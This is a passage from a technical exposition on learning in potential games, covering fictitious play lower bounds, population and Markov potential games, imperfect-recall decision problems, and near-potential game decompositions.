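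The lower bound is again $m^{\Omega(m)}$ rounds to reach an accuracy of one over a polynomial in $m$. It holds for constant and shrinking steps and for every regulariser that treats all actions alike, including the entropy that gives multiplicative weights. With a small enough constant step, Φ rises in every round, but the moves are too small to raise it by much, as in the earlier example of a player whose payoffs reverse after 1,000 rounds.

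### Many players and snakes in the box

With more players, fictitious play can be slower still. Anagnostides and colleagues give $n$ players two actions each, 0 and 1, so that the joint actions are the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube and each edge is a deviation by one player. They use a *snake in the box*, a path along the edges in which each new corner is adjacent to no earlier corner except the one just before it. Every player gets a payoff of 1 at the first corner of the snake, 2 at the second and so on, and 0 off the snake.

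For three players, one snake is 000, 001, 011, 111, 110, with payoffs rising from 1 to 5. At every corner before the last, exactly one player can gain by switching, and that switch leads to the next corner. No switch can skip ahead, because no edge joins two corners that are not consecutive on the snake.

Each player chooses the action that would have earned the most against the joint actions the others actually played, as in joint-strategy fictitious play without inertia. If players break ties in favor of the new action, they spend 1, 1, 3 and 11 rounds at the first four corners and first receive a payoff of 5 in round 17.

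The last of these waits differs from those in the two-player spiral because player 3 has to return to an action used at the start, action 0. By the time the players reach 111, action 0 would have earned 2 in total and action 1 would have earned 13, so action 0 has 11 to make up instead of 13. On longer snakes, players go back and forth many times, and old actions keep some of their payoff from earlier stages, which shortens the waits. Even so, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the stage for payoff $k$ lasts at least $(k-1)!$ rounds.

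Evdokimov showed in 1969 that the longest snake has at least $C \cdot 2^n$ corners for some constant $C > 0$. Fictitious play therefore needs at least about

$$(C\cdot 2^n)!$$

rounds, which is doubly exponential in the number of players. Players who take turns improving would also have to follow the whole snake, but would need only one move per corner, or about $C \cdot 2^n$ moves.

The bound is less extreme relative to the size of the game, because the payoff table has $2^n$ entries. The required accuracy is also very fine. The bound applies to any ε below 1 when payoffs run up to $C\cdot 2^n$, so after rescaling payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, ε must be about $1/2^n$.

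### An upper bound for lazy updates

The same mechanism limits how slow learning can be. Under the lazy, alternating updates described earlier, a player adopts a low-regret rule's proposal only if doing so gains the player at least $\varepsilon$, so the players make at most $R/\varepsilon$ updates. Bounding the convergence time also requires a bound on the wait between updates.

Suppose the last update was in round $T$ and the players are not at a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. Some player then has a best response that would gain more than 2ε. As long as nobody moves, that player's rule keeps proposing strategies that gain less than ε, so each round adds at least ε to its regret for not using the best response. Earlier rounds can offset at most $BT$ of this, where $B$ bounds the payoff difference between two strategies in one round. The regret in round $t$ is therefore at least $\varepsilon(t-T) -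 BT$. But a low-regret rule eventually keeps its regret below $\varepsilon t/2$, and combining the two gives

$$t \le 2\Big(1+\frac{B}{\varepsilon}\Big)T.$$

Each wait can thus multiply the number of elapsed rounds by a factor of order $1/\varepsilon$, and this can happen at most $R/\varepsilon$ times. Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that the players reach a 2ε-Nash equilibrium within $\exp(O(1/\varepsilon^2))$ rounds. Their argument gives a somewhat better bound, since multiplying the factors leads to an exponent of order $(1/\varepsilon)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ comes from replacing $1+z$ with the larger $e^z$.

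The spiral shows that such waits can happen. In the four-by-four game, the stages end after 1, 2, 6, 21, 97 and 552 rounds, and the ratio between successive numbers keeps growing. Anagnostides and colleagues' lower bound for follow the regularised leader also covers lazy and alternating updates, so no general analysis of low-regret rules can remove the exponential. For $\varepsilon = 1/2^n$, the sharper exponent is of order $n2^n$, the same order as the logarithm of $(C\cdot 2^n)!$. But the upper bound does not apply to fictitious play, because fictitious play does not guarantee low regret.

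### Why continuous time looks fast

Swenson, Murray and Kar's theorem on exponential convergence in regular potential games also applies to the spiral, but the exponential rate is in continuous time, and $t$ rounds of fictitious play correspond to only about $\ln t$ units of continuous time.

In the four-by-four game, the correspondence is exact if we set the clock to zero after round 1. With ties going to the new action, fictitious play always switches at the moment when two scores are equal, so the best-response dynamics from the same start change direction at times $\ln 2$, $\ln 6$, $\ln 21$, $\ln 97$ and $\ln 552$, after one change at time zero. The same calculation for larger spirals gives:

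| Actions per player | Rounds before the last switch | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 552 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 2.6 million | 14.8 |
| 8 | 59 billion | 24.8 |

After the last switch in the smallest game, the column player's probability of playing any action other than the equilibrium one is $552e^{-s}$ at time $s$. This convergence is exponential, but the constant 552 is the number of rounds that fictitious play needed to reach that switch. In terms of rounds $t$, the probability is $552/t$, so the column player's frequencies are within 1% of the equilibrium action only after about 55,000 rounds. In the game with eight actions, the constant is about 59 billion. The theorem allows such large constants because its constant may depend on the game and the starting point.

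The logarithmic clock does not explain the bound for multiplicative weights with a constant step, because the corresponding continuous-time process is the replicator equation, in which elapsed time is proportional to the number of rounds. In that equation, the log-odds between two actions are the accumulated difference in their payoffs, so an action that has fallen far behind should take just as long to recover.

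In some zero-sum games convergence stays slow forever, whereas on the spiral the frequencies approach equilibrium at rate $1/t$ once the players have reached the centre. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap in zero-sum games always shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$. Wang (2025) refuted this in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* with a ten-by-ten game in which the gap shrinks no faster than $t^{-1/3}$. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) constructed a game with rate $t^{-1/k}$ for each whole number $k \ge 2$.

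## Where expected utility is not multilinear

So far, each player has had their own strategy and has randomised independently. If several players share one strategy, or one player uses the same strategy at several moments, the expected payoff can contain squares or higher powers of a single probability, and is then no longer linear in that probability. A potential may still exist, but without multilinearity we cannot assume that its stationary points are exactly the equilibria, or that mixed equilibria are typically saddles, which players rarely reach.

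### Large populations

Sandholm (2000), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, studies populations so large that no single member affects anyone's payoff. In the simplest case there is one population. Its state $x$ lists the share of members who use each action, and everyone who uses action $i$ gets $F_i(x)$. The game has a potential $f$ if, for every action,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = F_i(x).$$

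When payoffs are differentiable, this is equivalent to $\partial F_i/\partial x_j = \partial F_j/\partial x_i$. Extra users of action $j$ must change the payoff to action $i$ exactly as much as extra users of $i$ change the payoff to $j$.

Congestion games meet this condition because two routes affect each other only through the roads they share. The potential replaces Rosenthal's sum of charges with an integral. Take the example with three drivers, but replace them with three units of traffic made up of very many tiny drivers. If $k$ units use Road A, which takes 10 minutes per unit, and the rest use Road B, which always takes 25 minutes, then

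$$f = -5k^2 - 25(3-k).$$

This function is strictly concave and peaks at $k = 2.5$, where both roads take 25 minutes. Milchtaich proves that if a population potential is concave, every equilibrium is a global maximum, so $k = 2.5$ is the only equilibrium split. The game with three drivers has seven equilibria.

As before, the potential differs from welfare. Total travel time at the equilibrium is 75 minutes, the same as if everyone took Road B, while putting 1.25 units on Road A would cut it to about 59. Sandholm shows that this inefficiency disappears if 1% more traffic raises travel time by the same percentage on every road. The potential is then a fixed multiple of the total payoff. For example, if Road B took 20 minutes per unit of traffic, the equilibrium would put two units on A and one on B, which also minimises total travel time.

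Sandholm proves that the equilibria are still exactly the states that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum of $f$. One member's choice does not change the state, so their payoff is still linear in their own mixed strategy, even though $f$ is not linear in $x$.

Sandholm's convergence theorem covers all dynamics $\dot x = V(x)$ that vary smoothly enough with the state and have two properties. Whenever the state moves, $V(x)\cdot F(x)$ is positive, so better-paid actions tend to grow. And the state comes to rest only at equilibria. Then

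$$\frac{df}{dt} = \nabla f(x)\cdot \dot x = F(x)\cdot V(x) > 0$$

whenever the state is moving, and from every start it approaches the set of equilibria. The proof uses the chain rule and never needs multilinearity. One dynamic that qualifies is that of Brown, von Neumann and Nash, in which members switch to actions that earn more than the average, at rates proportional to the excess. The replicator equation has only the first property, because it can also rest at states that are not equilibria.

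### Mixed states that attract

The conclusion about saddles does fail in a single population. Suppose its members meet in random pairs, and both members of a pair always get the same payoff. The payoff matrix $A$ is then symmetric, action $i$ earns $(Ax)_i$ on average, and the potential is half the mean payoff $x\cdot Ax$. Under the replicator equation, $\dot x_i = x_i[(Ax)_i - x\cdot Ax]$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x\cdot Ax) = 2\,\dot x\cdot Ax = 2\,\text{Var}_{i\sim x}\big[(Ax)_i\big].$$

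The first equality uses the symmetry of $A$. Mean payoff therefore never falls, a result that Sandholm traces to population genetics.

Now suppose that two members who meet do well only if they act differently:

| Common payoff | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

If a share $x$ of the population uses A, the mean payoff is $2x(1-x)$, which peaks at $x = 1/2$. The replicator equation becomes

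$$\dot x = x(1-x)(1-2x),$$

so from any start with both actions in use, the population approaches an even split. If 10% use A at first, the mean payoff rises from 0.18 to 0.5. In the terms of Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I*, the even split is evolutionarily stable, as is every strict local maximum of a population potential. A small group of newcomers who use a different mixture earn less than everyone else.

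If the row and column players came from two separate populations, the potential would be $p + q - 2pq$, and the even split would be a saddle. One population would settle on A and the other on B, and everyone would earn 1 instead of 1/2. Members of a single population cannot divide the roles this way because they don't know which role they have. They can only move along the diagonal $p = q$, where the even split maximizes the potential.

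In the matching game, by contrast, the potential for a single population is $\tfrac12\big(x^2 + (1-x)^2\big)$, which is lowest at the even split. The even split is still an equilibrium, since both actions earn 1/2 there, but a slight majority for either action makes that action more attractive, so the population moves away from the even split.

Even when a potential exists, mean payoff need not rise if the matrix is not symmetric. Milchtaich defines a population potential more broadly than Sandholm, requiring only that it change correctly along straight lines between states. Under this definition every symmetric two-action game has a potential, equal to half the two-player potential with both players using the same strategy. Sandholm also counts all two-action games as potential games, but has to redefine payoffs where the shares do not sum to one. In Monderer and Shapley's Prisoner's Dilemma,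 if a share $d$ of the population defects, the potential is $3d - d^2$ and the mean payoff is $6 - 3d - 2d^2$. As defection spreads, the potential rises from 0 to 2 and the mean payoff falls from 6 to 1.

In the population version of fictitious play that Hadikhanloo and colleagues describe, the whole population best-responds to the average of all past states. Monderer and Shapley's proof still works if payoffs change smoothly with the state, because the corrections to each step's gain are again second-order.

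As in the matching game, the averages can converge even when play does not. In the game where members want to differ, suppose everyone starts with A and breaks ties in favour of A. The whole population then alternates between A and B and earns 0 in every round.

### The absent-minded driver

One person can also share a strategy with themselves. In a puzzle by Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), a driver passes two motorway exits that look the same and cannot remember at either whether it is the first or the second. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. The driver has to use the same probability $p$ of driving on at both exits, so the expected payoff is

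$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The driver's expected payoff peaks at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Always driving on gives 1 and always leaving gives 0, so the driver does strictly better by randomising. This could not happen if the expected payoff were linear in $p$.

To compare this with a game, let two players with a common payoff handle one exit each, with a coin toss deciding who comes first. If they drive on with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected payoff is

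$$2p_1 + 2p_2 - 3p_1p_2.$$

This payoff function is multilinear, and setting $p_1 = p_2 = p$ recovers the driver's payoff. At $(2/3, 2/3)$ neither player can gain by deviating alone, so it is an equilibrium. If both probabilities rise or fall by $s$, the payoff drops by $3s^2$, but if one rises and the other falls by $s$, it increases by $3s^2$. The equilibrium is therefore a saddle. The players do better at $(1, 0)$, where one always drives on and the other always leaves, giving an expected payoff of 2. The absent-minded driver cannot use this improvement because it requires different behaviour at the two exits.

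The coin toss matters because the driver's best strategy is an equilibrium between the two players only if they don't know which exit they have. If player 1 always had the first exit, the payoff would be $4p_1 - 3p_1p_2$, and at $(2/3, 2/3)$ player 1 would gain by driving on with certainty.

### Teams that share a strategy

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that all players share a common payoff and that any interchangeable players must use the same strategy. If no small change that respects this requirement raises the payoff, the joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium, so no player can gain from any deviation, however large.

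The proof works by contradiction. Suppose one player could gain $g > 0$ by switching to some action, and that $k$ players are interchangeable with that player, counting the player too. Let all $k$ shift a small fraction λ of their probability to the action. By the multilinear expansion, the common payoff changes by

$$\lambda k g + \text{terms of order } \lambda^2,$$

which is positive for small λ, so the starting point was not a local maximum. Multilinearity of the underlying game thus does the work, even though the payoff is not linear in the shared strategy. The argument uses only the first-order term, so it applies to every stationary point, including minima such as the even split in the matching game.

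Without a common payoff, the shared mixed strategy with the best expected total may not be an equilibrium. Suppose the three drivers from the congestion game must all take Road A with the same probability $p$. Their expected total travel time is $75 - 45p + 60p^2$ minutes, which is lowest at $p = 3/8$. At that probability, a driver who takes Road A expects a trip of 17.5 minutes, compared with 25 on the other road, so each driver would gain by always taking Road A. The equilibrium is at $p = 3/4$, which maximises the expected potential, $-75 + 45p - 30p^2$.

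A group that trains one shared strategy can therefore get stuck. Emmons and colleagues point out that once the shared strategy is locally optimal, retraining a single member cannot help, so any improvement requires changing at least two. They prove that in non-degenerate games, a local optimum among shared strategies is also a local optimum among all joint strategies exactly when it is pure, that is, when no one randomises.

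To see how often the best shared strategy is mixed, Emmons and colleagues generated 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. In games with random payoffs, the best shared strategy they found was mixed in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. In coordination games, where the highest payoffs come from everyone choosing the same action, the best shared strategy they found was always pure.

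A pure shared strategy can be best even if the players could earn more by choosing different actions from one another. In another example from the same paper, ten robots get 1 if all choose action $a$, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses $b$ and the other nine choose $c$. If they share a strategy, their best chance of the second outcome is about 39%, when each chooses $b$ with probability 1/10 and $c$ otherwise, so they do better by all choosing $a$.

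### Equilibrium with oneself

Treating the driver as two people is one way to say what an equilibrium means for a forgetful player. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, define equilibria for a single player directly. A player's expected utility is a polynomial in their probabilities, and the player may have to use the same probabilities at several decision points that they cannot tell apart. What counts as an equilibrium depends on what the player imagines changing:

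- Under causal decision theory, the player considers changing only the current choice and assumes that they will follow, and have followed, their original strategy on every other visit.
- Under evidential decision theory, the player assumes that any change they make now also happens on every other visit to a decision point that looks the same.

The causal version also requires a belief about where the player is. Tewolde and colleagues make the probability of each decision point proportional to how often the player expects to visit it. With $p = 2/3$, the driver expects to reach the first exit once and the second 2/3 times, and so assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. Leaving now has expected utility $\tfrac25 \times 4 = 8/5$. Driving on has expected utility 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, which also averages 8/5 under these beliefs. The driver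 is indifferent, so $p = 2/3$ is an equilibrium.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that the equilibria under causal decision theory, with these beliefs, are exactly the first-order stationary points of expected utility. By the product rule, the derivative of expected utility with respect to an action's probability is the sum of the effects of changing that probability at one visit at a time. This derivative equals the expected number of visits times the causal value of the action. For the driver, the derivative is $\tfrac53 \times \tfrac85 = \tfrac83$ for both actions.

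In potential games, no player at a stationary point can gain from a large deviation either, but this is not true of a forgetful player. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' games, the player chooses among three actions with probabilities $l$, $c$ and $r$ at one type of decision point, and between two actions with probabilities $x$ and $y$ at another. The expected utility is

$$5\,l\,r\,x + r\,y.$$

| Strategy | Expected utility | Equilibrium under causal theory | Equilibrium under evidential theory |
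|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 1$, $x = 1$ | 0 | yes | no |
| $r = 1$, $y = 1$ | 1 | yes | yes |
| $l = r = 1/2$, $x = 1$ | 5/4 | yes | yes |

At the first strategy, all the derivatives are zero, because the player gets the payoff of 5 only by using two different actions on two visits to the same type of decision point, so changing the action on just one visit gains nothing. But if the player shifts a probability of ε from the middle action equally to the other two, expected utility rises to $5\varepsilon^2/4$, so the strategy is not even a local maximum. The evidential theory rules it out because, under that theory, the player evaluates the change on both visits together. The second strategy passes both tests but is not the best, since improving it requires changes at both types of decision point.

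If no path through the game passes through two indistinguishable decision points, expected utility is linear in the probabilities at each type of decision point, and the two kinds of equilibrium coincide. In general, finding the best strategy is NP-hard. Finding an equilibrium under the causal theory to exponentially fine precision is CLS-complete in many games, including the absent-minded driver's, so it is as hard as finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game. At coarser precision, the bound of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ that Anagnostides and colleagues prove for regret matching+ also applies, because their result covers smooth functions that are not multilinear.

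### Markov games

In each round of a Markov game, the players see the current state $s$ and choose actions. Their actions affect both their rewards in that round and the next state, which also depends on $s$. Player $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ gives a probability distribution over actions for every state, and $V_i^s(\pi)$ is the player's expected total reward from state $s$ onwards when the players follow the policies $\pi$. Rewards $t$ rounds ahead are weighted by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

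Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, call this a Markov potential game if there are functions $\Phi_s$ such that, for every state $s$, player $i$ and alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

$$V_i^s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i^s(\pi) = \Phi_s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi).$$

A Markov game can fail to be a Markov potential game even if the rewards in each state form a potential game. In an example from Leonardos and colleagues, player 1 gets 2 per round in the first state and player 2 gets 2 per round in the second. Actions do not affect current rewards, so each state is trivially a potential game. But play moves to the other state exactly when the players choose different actions. In the first state, player 1 therefore wants to match and player 2 wants to mismatch, as in matching pennies, so there is no equilibrium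 in deterministic policies. Leonardos and colleagues prove that every Markov potential game has such an equilibrium, so this game is not a Markov potential game.

Even players who broadly agree about which states are better may lack an exact potential. Take the earlier coordination game in which each player prefers a different match, with payoffs of 3 and 1 at (Top, Left) and 1 and 3 at (Bottom, Right). Suppose they play it again after (Top, Left), but any other outcome ends the game. With probabilities $p$ of Top and $q$ of Left, the difference between their values is

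$$\frac{2(p+q-1)}{1-\gamma pq}.$$

An exact potential exists only if this is a function of $p$ alone plus a function of $q$ alone. That is true at γ = 0, where only the current round counts, but not for any larger γ.

Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain a state with opposed interests. In another example by Leonardos and colleagues, the players first play a constant-sum game. In the next round, each receives what the other got, scaled up to cancel the discounting. Both always end up with the same total from the two rounds, so the conflict has no effect on their incentives.

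A potential is guaranteed if every state is a potential game and the players' actions do not affect which states come next. How often each state occurs is then fixed, so a player's value is still linear in their own policy. A potential is also guaranteed if all players receive the same reward in every state, but a player's value is then usually not linear in their own policy.

### What replaces linearity in Markov games

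Expected utility is nonlinear here because a player who returns to a state uses the same probabilities again, like the driver at the second exit. Suppose a player earns 1 in every round they work, and the game ends the first time they do not. If they work with probability $p$ each round, their value is $p/(1-\gamma p)$. The slope at $p = 0$ is 1, so if the value were linear in $p$, moving to $p = 1$ would gain 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it gains 10.

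The first-order gain can therefore be much smaller than the true gain, but it can't be zero unless the true gain is. Leonardos and colleagues use a property called gradient domination, which earlier work had established for a single decision-maker:

$$\text{gap}_i(\pi) \le \frac{D}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\pi_i'}\,\langle \pi_i' - \pi_i, \nabla_i \Phi(\pi)\rangle.$$

Φ is the average of $\Phi_s$ over the starting states, and the gap is measured from the same random start. In a static potential game, the two sides would be equal without the factor in front. The constant $D$ is the largest ratio, across states, of the share of discounted time that play can spend in a state to the probability of starting there.

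The factor comes from a difference in how often the old and new policies visit each state. The advantage of an action in a state is the gain from using it once and then returning to the old policy. The total gain from a new policy is a weighted sum of the advantages of its actions, with each state weighted by how often the new policy visits it. The first-order gain uses how often the old policy visits it instead. If play starts in a state with probability $\mu$, the old policy spends at least a share $(1-\gamma)\mu$ of the time there, so the new weight is at most $D/(1-\gamma)$ times the old one. If play never starts in some state, $D$ can be infinite. The old policy might then never reach a valuable state, in which case the first-order gain would not depend on the actions chosen there.

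Stationary points of Φ are therefore still equilibria when the game can start in any state. The instability of mixed policies also carries over. If Φ has a local maximum at which every player uses every action in every state, then all advantages are zero there. A player who changes policy alone therefore leaves Φ unchanged, and the argument from the multilinear case shows that Φ is constant. The absent-minded driver has a strict maximum at a mixed strategy only because the driver cannot tell the exits apart, whereas players in a Markov game can see the state.

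### Rates for Markov potential games

If all players independently follow projected gradient ascent, they again jointly follow it on Φ. The potential is no longer a polynomial, but it still rises in every round if the step is small enough, because its gradient changes at a bounded rate. Leonardos and colleagues conclude that the players reach an ε-Nash equilibrium in at least one of the first $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, the same order as in static potential games. The constant is much larger, because it grows with $D^2$, the number of states and $1/(1-\gamma)^5$. With γ = 0.99, the last factor is ten billion. If players estimate gradients from sampled play, the bound rises to order $1/\varepsilon^6$.

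According to the survey in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026), Sun and colleagues later improved the bound for exact values to order $1/\varepsilon$. Their players use natural policy gradient, which updates the probabilities in each state much as multiplicative weights does, and the result requires a margin between the best action and the others. For long-run average rewards instead of discounted ones, Cheng and colleagues obtained bounds of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ with exact gradients and $1/\varepsilon^5$ with samples.

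Etesami removes $D$ from the bounds and lets players observe only their own realised costs. If players hold their policies fixed while collecting samples, the average best-response gap after $T$ rounds is of order $T^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. If they update after every observation, without restarting the game, it is of order $T^{-2/15}$. Ignoring constants, reaching an average gap of 0.1 takes about 10,000 rounds in the first case and 32 million in the second. Both bounds also include a term that does not shrink with time and depends on how much one player's action can alter the transitions between states, so they are most useful when each player has little influence on the next state.

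For a single decision-maker, gradient domination also leads to faster last-iterate convergence, because every stationary point is optimal. A small gradient then means that little improvement remains. In a Markov potential game, different equilibria can have different potentials, so players may pass close to a poor equilibrium, where the gradient is small, even though the potential can still increase substantially. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) studies a wider class of games, in which utility can depend nonlinearly on how often play visits each state. It proves that in the potential case all best-response gaps still go to zero under independent gradient ascent, but notes that the faster single-player rates do not follow directly.

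## Games that are only close to having a potential

A tiny change to one payoff can destroy an exact potential, so payoffs estimated from data will almost never pass the closed-path test. Players may still learn in much the same way as in a nearby potential game, as they did in the simulations by Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues with highly correlated payoffs. Separating the incentives that a potential can represent from those it cannot helps show when this happens.

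### Splitting a game into three parts

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) represents a game as a graph. Each joint action is a node, and an edge connects two joint actions if a single player can switch between them. The flow along each edge equals the gain of the player who switches.

In a potential game, the flow along every edge equals the change in Φ. In any other game, we can choose the Φ that fits best by minimising the sum, over all edges, of the squared differences between the flow and the change in Φ. These differences, or errors, also form a flow. Setting the derivative of the sum with respect to Φ($a$) to zero shows that the errors on the edges leading out of $a$ add up to zero, so as much of the error flow enters each joint action as leaves it. Candogan and colleagues call such a flow harmonic.

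Each player's payoffs split in the same way:

- The non-strategic part is the player's average payoff over their own actions, with the others' actions fixed. It has no effect on incentives.
- The potential part gives the player the incentives that Φ describes.
- The harmonic part contains the remaining incentives, which push the players around in cycles.

If a game has a pure equilibrium, changing only its non-strategic part can make its pure equilibria exactly the Pareto-optimal joint actions. A joint action is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse.

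The harmonic part of a two-by-two game is always a multiple of matching pennies. Up to sign, that multiple is the closed-path sum divided by 8. In Yildiz's altered Prisoner's Dilemma the sum is 1, so the harmonic part is one eighth of matching pennies.

*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Legacci and colleagues, 2025) splits Shapley's game into a potential part and a harmonic part. The best-fitting Φ is 1/2 higher at the six joint actions where one player earns 1 than at the three where both earn 0. The harmonic part is rock-paper-scissors with relabelled actions and stakes of 1/2. The potential part therefore draws the players to those six joint actions, which make up Shapley's cycle, and the harmonic part drives them around it.

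### Adding matching pennies to the matching game

Suppose we add ε times matching pennies to the matching game, with ε > 0:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 + ε, 1 − ε | −ε, ε |
| Bottom | −ε, ε | 1 + ε, 1 − ε |

The row player gains 1 + 2ε by moving from a mismatch to a match, and the column player gains 1 − 2ε. Around the closed path through all four cells, the movers' gains sum to 8ε in absolute value, so the game has no exact potential for any nonzero ε.

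When ε is below 1/2, however, both players still want to match, and the original Φ becomes a weighted potential with weights 1 + 2ε and 1 − 2ε. At ε = 1/2, the column player gets 1/2 in every cell and is indifferent. Above 1/2, the column player wants to mismatch, and best responses cycle as in matching pennies.

Fictitious play is even less sensitive to ε, since its frequencies approach equilibrium for every value except possibly 1/2. This follows from Monderer and Shapley's theorem for weighted potentials when ε is below 1/2, and from Robinson's theorem when ε is above 1/2, because the best responses are then those of a zero-sum game. At 1/2, the game is of the type that Monderer and Sela used as their counterexample.

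*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) takes each deviation by a single player and finds the difference between what that player gains from it in one game and in another. The distance δ between the two games is the largest of these differences. The example is at distance 2ε from the matching game. No potential game is closer, because the four gains would have to change by a total of 8ε to sum to zero, as they must in a potential game, so at least one of them would have to change by 2ε or more.

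This distance rises steadily with ε, but best-response behaviour stays the same until ε reaches 1/2 and then changes completely. Below 1/2, the whole distance comes from the units in which we measure the two players' utilities. Candogan and colleagues therefore also consider multiplying each player's payoffs by a weight of at least 1 before looking for the closest potential game. In the example, multiplying the column player's payoffs by (1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε) reduces the distance to zero. With or without these weights, the search is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods can solve. Results about best responses and fictitious play carry over from the rescaled game to the original, but results about log-linear learning do not.

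### What players learn near a potential game

Suppose a game is at distance δ from some potential game and has $h$ joint actions. Candogan and colleagues first consider players who improve one at a time in random order. Such players either stop at an equilibrium or keep returning to the same joint actions. If they keep returning, take a closed path on which one of the switches gains α. Every other switch also gains something, so the gains sum to at least α. In the potential game, the gains along the same path sum to zero. Each gain differs by at most δ between the two games, and the path has at most $h$ steps, so

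$$\alpha \le \delta h.$$

With probability one, the players are therefore at a δ$h$-Nash equilibrium in every round from some point on. The same holds if they always choose best responses.

This bound can be very weak. In the example it equals 8ε, which is more than any player could gain once ε exceeds 1/6. Yet the players reach an exact equilibrium for every ε below 1/2. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of players, reaching 1,024 for ten players with two actions each, so δ has to be tiny for the result to be useful in such games.

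For log-linear learning at noise level τ, a change of at most δ in every gain multiplies each choice probability by at most $e^{2\delta/\tau}$. These factors can compound over $h-1$ moves, so the long-run probability of a joint action differs from the formula $e^{\Phi(a)/\tau}/Z$ by at most

$$\frac{e^{2\delta(h-1)/\tau} - 1}{e^{2\delta(h-1)/\tau} + 1}.$$

In the example with ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, the bound allows an error of 0.83. The actual error is about 0.003, since each match has a long-run probability of 43.7% instead of 44.0%. As τ goes to zero, the bound approaches 1 and becomes useless, but Candogan and colleagues still show that every stochastically stable joint action has a potential within $4\delta(h-1)$ of the maximum and is a $4\delta h$-Nash equilibrium.

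The result for fictitious play depends on the number of players $n$ instead of the number of joint actions. The proof again bounds the change in Φ in one round, but each player's gain may now differ by δ from the change in Φ that it causes. If the largest best-response gap is $g$, then for some constant $K$,

$$\Phi(x(t+1)) - \Phi(x(t)) \ge \frac{g - n\delta}{t+1} - \frac{K}{(t+1)^2}.$$

Late in the process, Φ therefore rises whenever $g$ is clearly above $n\delta$, which forces the frequencies to keep returning near the $n\delta$-Nash equilibria. The frequencies can leave, but Φ rises while they are away. In the limit, Φ is at least its lowest value among the $n\delta$-Nash equilibria.

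Many joint strategies far from equilibrium can meet this condition. Candogan and colleagues prove that if the game has finitely many equilibria and δ is small enough, the frequencies end up in small neighbourhoods of the equilibria, and these neighbourhoods shrink to the equilibria as δ goes to zero.

An ordinal potential does not give the same protection against small changes in payoffs, as another of their games shows:

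| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

If θ is slightly positive, the game has an ordinal potential, and players who improve their payoffs one at a time stop at (Bottom, Right). If θ is slightly negative, they cycle through all four cells forever, and at one of those cells the column player could gain 2 by switching columns. The closed-path sum is about 4 in both cases, so both games are at a distance of about 1 from the nearest exact potential game.

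### Potentialness as a predictor

The guarantees above say little about games far from any potential game. Bichler and colleagues test how well the relative sizes of the two strategic parts predict convergence in such games. If $P$ and $H$ are the lengths of the potential and harmonic flows, meaning the square roots of their summed squares, they define

$$\text{potentialness} = \frac{P}{P+H}.$$

It is 1 for an exact potential game and 0 for a purely harmonic one. In the example above, it equals 1/(1 + 2ε), which falls to 1/2 at ε = 1/2, where best responses begin to cycle.

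For each size of game, Bichler and colleagues generated a million games with independent random payoffs. They grouped the games by potentialness and ran multiplicative weights for up to 2,000 rounds with slowly shrinking steps. Play rarely converged in games with a potentialness below 0.4 and mostly converged above 0.6. This is partly because multiplicative weights can converge only to a strict pure equilibrium, and games with higher potentialness are more likely to have one. But even among games with such an equilibrium, convergence was more common at higher potentialness. The pattern was the same for random and uniform starting points.

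Among well-known games, the rule converged to a pure equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has a potentialness of 1, and in a version of the Battle of the Sexes with a potentialness of 0.94. (The version in Candogan and colleagues' paper has an exact potential, so its potentialness is 1.) The rule did not converge in Shapley's game, which has a potentialness of 0.366, or in matching pennies, which has a potentialness of 0.

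Bichler and colleagues also study auctions and contests with a finite grid of bids. Potentialness is lowest in the all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids. If the bidders know each other's valuations, this auction has no pure equilibrium and learning does not converge. Potentialness is much higher in first-price and second-price auctions, where learning does converge. If bidders in the all-pay auction instead have private valuations, potentialness rises, and with two or four possible valuations the auction has a pure equilibrium that the bidders can learn.

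The potentialness at which learning begins to converge differs between these games. When Bichler and colleagues varied the weights on the potential and harmonic parts of each auction, convergence began where a strict pure equilibrium appeared. This threshold was highest for the all-pay auction.

Potentialness also depends on the units of utility. Multiplying the column player's payoffs in the matching game by 100 lowers potentialness from 1 to 0.505, although neither player's best responses change. With ε = 0.6, the example above has a potentialness of about 0.45, yet the players have the same best responses as in matching pennies.

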